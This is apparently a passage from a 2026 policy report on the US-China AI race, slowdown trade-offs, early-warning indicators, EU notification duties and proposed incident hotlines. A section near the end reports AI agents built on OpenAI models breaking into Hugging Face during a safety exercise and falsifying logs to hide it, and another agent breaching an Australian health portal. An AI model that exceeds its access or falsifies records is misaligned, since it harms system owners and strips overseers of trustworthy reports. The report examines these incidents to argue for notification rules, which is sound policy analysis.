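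Anthropic has adopted the first two on its own, and Amodei proposes making the third law. The late training run causes only a short delay because other research continues in the meantime.

According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The months don't count equally in the model, where the first month of slowdown adds 3 percentage points to China's chance of crossing the threshold first and the seventh adds 9.

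Qian replies that no lead ever seems to be enough. People in Washington couldn't tell her how large a lead would be enough, but they still wanted stricter export controls first, so that the country would be more comfortable with slowing down. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

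The formula partly answers Qian. If officials state in advance what risk of a Chinese crossing they would accept, they can calculate the lead they need. A six-month slowdown at a 10 per cent risk, with a standard deviation of 4.2 months, requires a lead of 11.4 months. Officials could still change the target later, but they would have to do so openly.

Lifland makes the opposite objection to Amodei. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He would therefore pause research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. If he is right about the time needed, it matters very little whether the lead is six months or nine.

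Parrack thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to measure. He puts the American advantage in total computing power at about nine to one. Even if China caught up in ability, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers, including ones that defend against attacks. It could also slow its research to China's pace and spend the remaining computing power on safety and security. Slowing down might add little delay, because safety failures already set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The argument is stronger for economic and military competition than for cyberattacks or engineered diseases, where a single success could do great harm even if the defender has far more chips.

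### Whether foreign developers would slow down too

All these calculations assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed when American ones slow down. ChinaTalk argues that they probably couldn't, because following American companies helps them advance faster. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can adopt methods that others have already tested, and buy practice tasks and datasets months later for much less than American companies paid. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow anyone. Chhabra thinks that losing distillation alone would put them about 18 months behind.

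If Chinese developers lose some fraction of each month by which American ones slow down, a six-month American slowdown has these effects:

| Share of the slowdown that carries over to China | Mean lag afterwards | Chance that China crosses first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 41% |
| Half | 4 months | 17% |
| All | 7 months | 5% |

Nobody has measured this share, but it probably falls as the slowdown gets longer, because Chinese developers can keep learning from American models already on sale until they have nearly caught up. After that they would have to progress by themselves. So a short slowdown may shrink the American lead only a little, but a pause of several years would give even a slow independent developer time to overtake the United States.

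The effect of a slowdown on the American lead also depends on its form. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limits computing power or the use of AI in research. Delaying releases could instead lengthen the lead, because American companies would keep improving their models while Chinese companies waited longer for something to copy. A six-month delay could increase the true lag from 7 months to as much as 13. Testers who compared only release dates would miss this change.

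The weakest part of this argument is the estimate of how much Chinese companies gain by following. The Institute for Progress based its figure of 6.5 months partly on experiments with R1, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that such evidence is scarce. Chan said in written testimony to a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He also pointed to innovations in Chinese companies' published research. Theft would also defeat a release delay, because the thief wouldn't have to wait.

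Chinese developers might also react in ways the table leaves out. Beijing could see an American slowdown as a chance to take the lead and move chips from commercial services to research. It could also take the slowdown as a sign that the danger is real and slow down too. Lifland hopes a pause would show China that the United States is serious. No country has yet slowed its developers enough to show which reaction is more likely.

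## International early warning

A government that expects a dangerous development abroad within a year or so still needs to know when it is about to happen. Early warning requires choosing what to watch, noticing a change, checking that it is real, and telling someone who can act on it in time.

Confirming a warning and passing it on both take time. Suppose analysts notice something odd eight months before a foreign model crosses a threshold. They spend two months confirming it and another month getting the warning to the health ministry. That leaves five months, so hospitals that need six months to repair their software will finish a month late. If the analysts had sent the warning unconfirmed and the ministry had acted on it immediately, the hospitals would have had seven months. The value of early warning therefore depends heavily on whether officials will act on a warning that may be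 wrong.

### What to watch

The changes in this table are illustrations, not official limits. Each has at least one innocent explanation.

| What to watch | Change that deserves a closer look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Private cyber tests | A foreign model comes within two months of the frontier | American companies have delayed their releases |
| Ability compared with chips | A model is much better than its developer's chips would suggest | An efficient method, or distillation |
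| Publications | A productive research group stops publishing | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
| Data purchases | A developer orders thousands of hacking or virology tasks | A defensive or medical product |
| Use of chips | A company moves tens of thousands of chips away from serving customers | Falling demand, or repairs |
| Construction | A 100-megawatt site has heavy cooling and no known customer | A cryptocurrency mine |
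| Automated research | A company's AI agents use computing worth more than its researchers' pay | High internal prices for computing |
| Attacks | Reports of AI-assisted attacks rise suddenly | Better reporting, or attackers using American models |

Some of these changes come too late to give much warning. A rise in reports of AI-assisted attacks, for example, comes after the attackers already have the models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more such reports in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

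Automated AI research could give the earliest warning of a dangerous development, but outsiders can seldom see it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A covert project would not publish such a figure. Sarma and colleagues consider automated research the most relevant indicator of rapid gains, but warn that outsiders' inferences from indirect signs will be much less reliable than developers' own monitoring.

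The leading American models are a useful indicator of what Chinese models will soon do, because Chinese models have been reaching the same levels four to ten months later, but defenders need access to the American models to use this indicator. A security researcher quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* studies the leading models to see how skills such as finding software flaws are developing, and worries that restricting access would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what is coming. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone.

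### Tripwires

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advised against tying each indicator to a fixed government response. Under such a rule, a certain test score could automatically trigger new export controls. In their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), they point out that models had already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about their importance when a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

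But the same review recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, including an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic counted AI as leading 26 per cent of its research and development in August, although "leading" and "substantially automating" may not mean the same thing.

Wasil and colleagues recommended defined triggers that would activate an emergency plan when crossed. This would speed up the response, because officials who debate every step lose weeks and may talk themselves out of a threshold once a model has crossed it. However, a rival that knows the threshold can stay just below it, or cross it deliberately to provoke a reaction. Governments could reasonably make the first steps automatic, such as a meeting within two days, a new round of tests and a notice to allies. Officials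 should decide case by case whether to impose sanctions or change the pace of domestic development.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose that in 2 per cent of years a foreign country has a hidden project near a capability threshold. The warning system sounds an alarm in 80 per cent of those years, but also in 5 per cent of the others. In 1,000 such years, the results would on average be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
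|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden project near a threshold | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No such project | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 25 per cent chance that the project exists. In general, if b is the share of years with a project, h the share of those years in which the alarm sounds, and f the share of other years in which it sounds,

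chance that an alarm is real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Most alarms are false because years without a project are much more common than years with one. Catching every real project would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 25 per cent to only 29, while halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 40. This chance also depends heavily on b, the share of years with such a project, which nobody knows. If b were 10 per cent, the chance would be 64 per cent.

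Watching more indicators can make false alarms more frequent. If analysts watch 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a quiet year, at least one will give a false alarm in 64 per cent of quiet years (1 − 0.95^20). So one unusual reading should start an inquiry, and the system should issue an alarm only when several readings point to the same development.

A second alarm from an independent source of the same quality would raise the chance from 25 per cent to 84 per cent. If the second source half the time just repeats what the first one reports, the chance rises only to 36 per cent. This can easily happen between allies. If Berlin hears the same warning from Washington and London, both may have got it from the same informant.

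A 25 per cent chance is about 12 times the starting 2 per cent and is enough to justify substantial action. At those odds, a response is worthwhile if it does at least about three times as much good when the alarm is real as it does harm when the alarm is false.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Justified at 25 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy new satellite images, question sources again, rerun tests | Staff time and some money | Yes |
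| Tell hospitals and power companies to repair known flaws sooner | Money, mostly spent on useful work | Yes |
| Ask the other government privately | May reveal what analysts can see | Usually |
| Accuse it publicly or impose sanctions | Damaged relations and credibility | Only after confirmation |
| Drop safety checks at home to move faster | A more dangerous model at home | No |
| Sabotage the suspected site | Possible war | No |

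The last two would still be bad ideas if the alarm had an 84 per cent chance of being real, because they can cause a disaster even when it is. A year without an alarm is more informative here than an alarm, since it lowers the chance of a project from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The reduction is smaller for a carefully hidden project.

### Legal duties to notify

The EU's AI Act requires some foreign developers to notify the European Commission directly about models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 52, a developer must give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the law's test for these capabilities, or of knowing that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A company that has already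 reserved the chips for a training run that large may therefore have to give notice before it finishes training.

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute reaches 10^25 floating-point operations. A notification is little evidence of danger, because nearly every frontier model reaches that threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach it in about three days. The requirement is more useful for keeping a list of powerful models than for warning of dangerous ones. The Commission has to publish the list, so governments outside Europe can read it, except for the confidential details.

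Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The early signatories included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer.

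The Act doesn't cover models built exclusively for military use, and it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A covert project that never sells anything in Europe would have no duty to notify anyone.

### Shared tests and scientific panels

Joint testing gives a more direct warning about a particular model. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, seven days after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company was due to publish the weights. The institutes warned that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Four days is enough time to alert security teams, but far too little for a hospital that needs months to prepare.

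A wider network of government AI institutes began work in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, which should make it easier to trust one another's results, but they have no duty to warn each other about a dangerous model.

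The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise existing research in an annual report, and their mandate excludes military uses. The panel could help countries agree on what a dangerous capability is, but a yearly report can't give early warning when Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

### The Five Eyes warning

The most prominent government warning of 2026, dated 22 June, came from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of six agencies wrote that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence within months. They told organisations to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, install security fixes faster, deal with obsolete systems, restrict access to important ones, and rehearse for a breach.

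The statement names no foreign developer or country. Officials told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* that it was urgent partly because Chinese and Japanese models were improving fast and had moved closer to the frontier sooner than intelligence agencies expected. The Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, gets its results by switching between other companies' models. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 six days before the statement.

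The agencies were right about the timing. Just over six weeks later, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level, so the danger to four of the five countries came from an ally rather than from China.

But the statement gave no probability or threshold, so nobody can score it properly as a forecast. It worked better as advice, because every step it recommended would have been worthwhile even if the warning had been false, and none required the agencies to reveal how they knew.

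### The line between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024, and the talks went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic.

The two governments tried again after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a government-to-government dialogue. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed that the dialogue would include an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

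Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Both governments promise a channel for incidents and a further exchange of views by or in November.

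The announcements left most practical questions open. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments still hadn't publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the main AI result Bessent described from the trip was an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two governments have committed to the channel, but there is little public evidence that it works yet.

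Which AI incidents the US and China should report to each other is also unsettled. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests notifying the other side when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but produce many more alerts. He also points out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents to it.

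Both versions start with an incident, so a Chinese or American company that trained a model able to run full cyberattacks without anything going wrong would have nothing to report. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release might help more with that problem. He described it in a speech on 10 November, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). But exchanging methods would not give either country the other's test results, and Trump has said that he doesn't want to open up American AI to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him putting the American lead at one to two years, longer than the lag that testers measure.

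### OpenAI's agents and the missing notice

In 2026, American developers' models broke into outside systems during tests, showing the kind of event an incident line would have to handle. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

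The Hugging Face incident was public by August, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. The United States and China agreed on their incident line on 20 September, so China had no such line when the news broke, though its officials could have read about the incident in the press.

Australia was a closer test, because the system belonged to a friendly government and held health data. VOA dates neither the breach nor the moment when Australian officials learned of it, so its account doesn't show how long they waited or who told them. An incident report should include these times:

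- when the agent got in,
- when the developer noticed,
- when the owner of the system found out,
- when the developer's government and the owner's government found out.

Without them, nobody can tell whether a notification rule would have helped.

The falsified logs make prompt notice from the developer more important, since victims may not be able to work out from their own records what happened. But the developer can only report what it has noticed. If it takes three weeks to discover the breach, and a five-day reporting deadline starts only then, the victim may not be notified for almost four weeks.

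A hotline would also have to deal with suspicion. If 700 American agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might well have taken it for a deliberate attack. An American official could say it was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. Within hours, technical staff on both sides would need to exchange enough evidence, such as the agents' instructions and the developer's logs, to make the explanation believable.

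Bessent said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. That settles who should be held accountable in American politics, but foreign governments also need someone who is obliged to notify them of such incidents.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to extend some of these duties to the whole G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards: human control of AI systems, disclosure by developers of risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. IBTimes UK reports that UK AISI should publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and that Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027.

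The compact is still a proposal, and Trump may not accept it. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A compact without the United States would leave out the country whose developers are most likely to cross a threshold first.

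A G20 promise to report dangerous AI developments may also come late. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the most important development could happen before leaders sign it. Burnham can reduce this risk by starting incident reporting with a few willing governments early in 2027.

### Proposals for faster warning

A hotline is cheap and quick to set up, but it only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls between technical staff would be a good start. Wasil and colleagues add that emergency drills can show which parts of a response plan fail.

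According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of *Red Lines* (2026), CNAS proposes two other measures. One is a centre where American companies and agencies would share intelligence about AI threats, as banks already do about cyberattacks. The other would require the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major foreign model's release.

A 72-hour assessment of Kimi K3 would have come out on 19 July, eight days before the planned release of the weights instead of four. Testing this quickly is less thorough because it leaves less time for elicitation, and readers may take a low score as reassurance. The initial assessment should therefore report mainly what the model has already managed to do, and testers should follow it with a fuller one.

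Nuclear safety offers a precedent for requiring states to warn each other of danger. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not announce it until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others immediately of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. An AI agent that falsifies its logs may leave nothing as detectable as radiation, so an AI convention would depend more on honest reporting than the nuclear one does.

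| Proposal | Best at warning of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | An accident under way | The other side may not answer or believe it |
| Shared warning centre | Attacks and suspicious accounts | Usually limited to allies and their companies |
| Mandatory cross-border notice | Incidents that companies would rather hide | Depends on detection and honesty |
| 72-hour assessment | Released foreign models | Rushed, and blind to unreleased models |

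For Germany or India, mandatory notice would probably add the most, because a hotline between Washington and Beijing doesn't include them.

### Exposing sources and speeding the race

Intelligence agencies have a reason not to share warnings, because sharing them can expose a source. If the United States tells ten governments that a particular Chinese laboratory has passed an internal cyber test, China may find out and identify the source, who would then be unable to provide further warnings.

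Agencies can protect a source by sharing the conclusion and the recommended defences without the evidence, as the Five Eyes statement did. Recipients then can't judge how good the evidence is or notice that two warnings rest on the same source. The sender can at least give a probability and a confidence level, and say whether it collected the information itself. Test results on released models expose no informant, so governments can share them much more freely.

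The other objection is that warnings could speed up the race they are meant to make safer. If Beijing learned that an American developer was three months from automating its research, it might move every available chip to its own projects. Sarma and colleagues note more generally that forecasts can change what they predict by attracting money and talent or creating urgency. Semafor reported in May that some sceptics thought a dialogue with China could backfire.

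The risk of helping a rival build a better model is a good reason to keep training methods and detailed progress reports out of the warning channel. It is a much weaker reason to withhold notice of an accident, which gives a rival little such help. American companies also publish a lot of the alarming information themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

A lack of communication can also speed up a race, because each side may assume the worst about the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She proposes reciprocal reporting of safety incidents and exchanges on how to evaluate models. Reciprocity would limit what either side gives away, and a government that stopped receiving reports could stop sending them.
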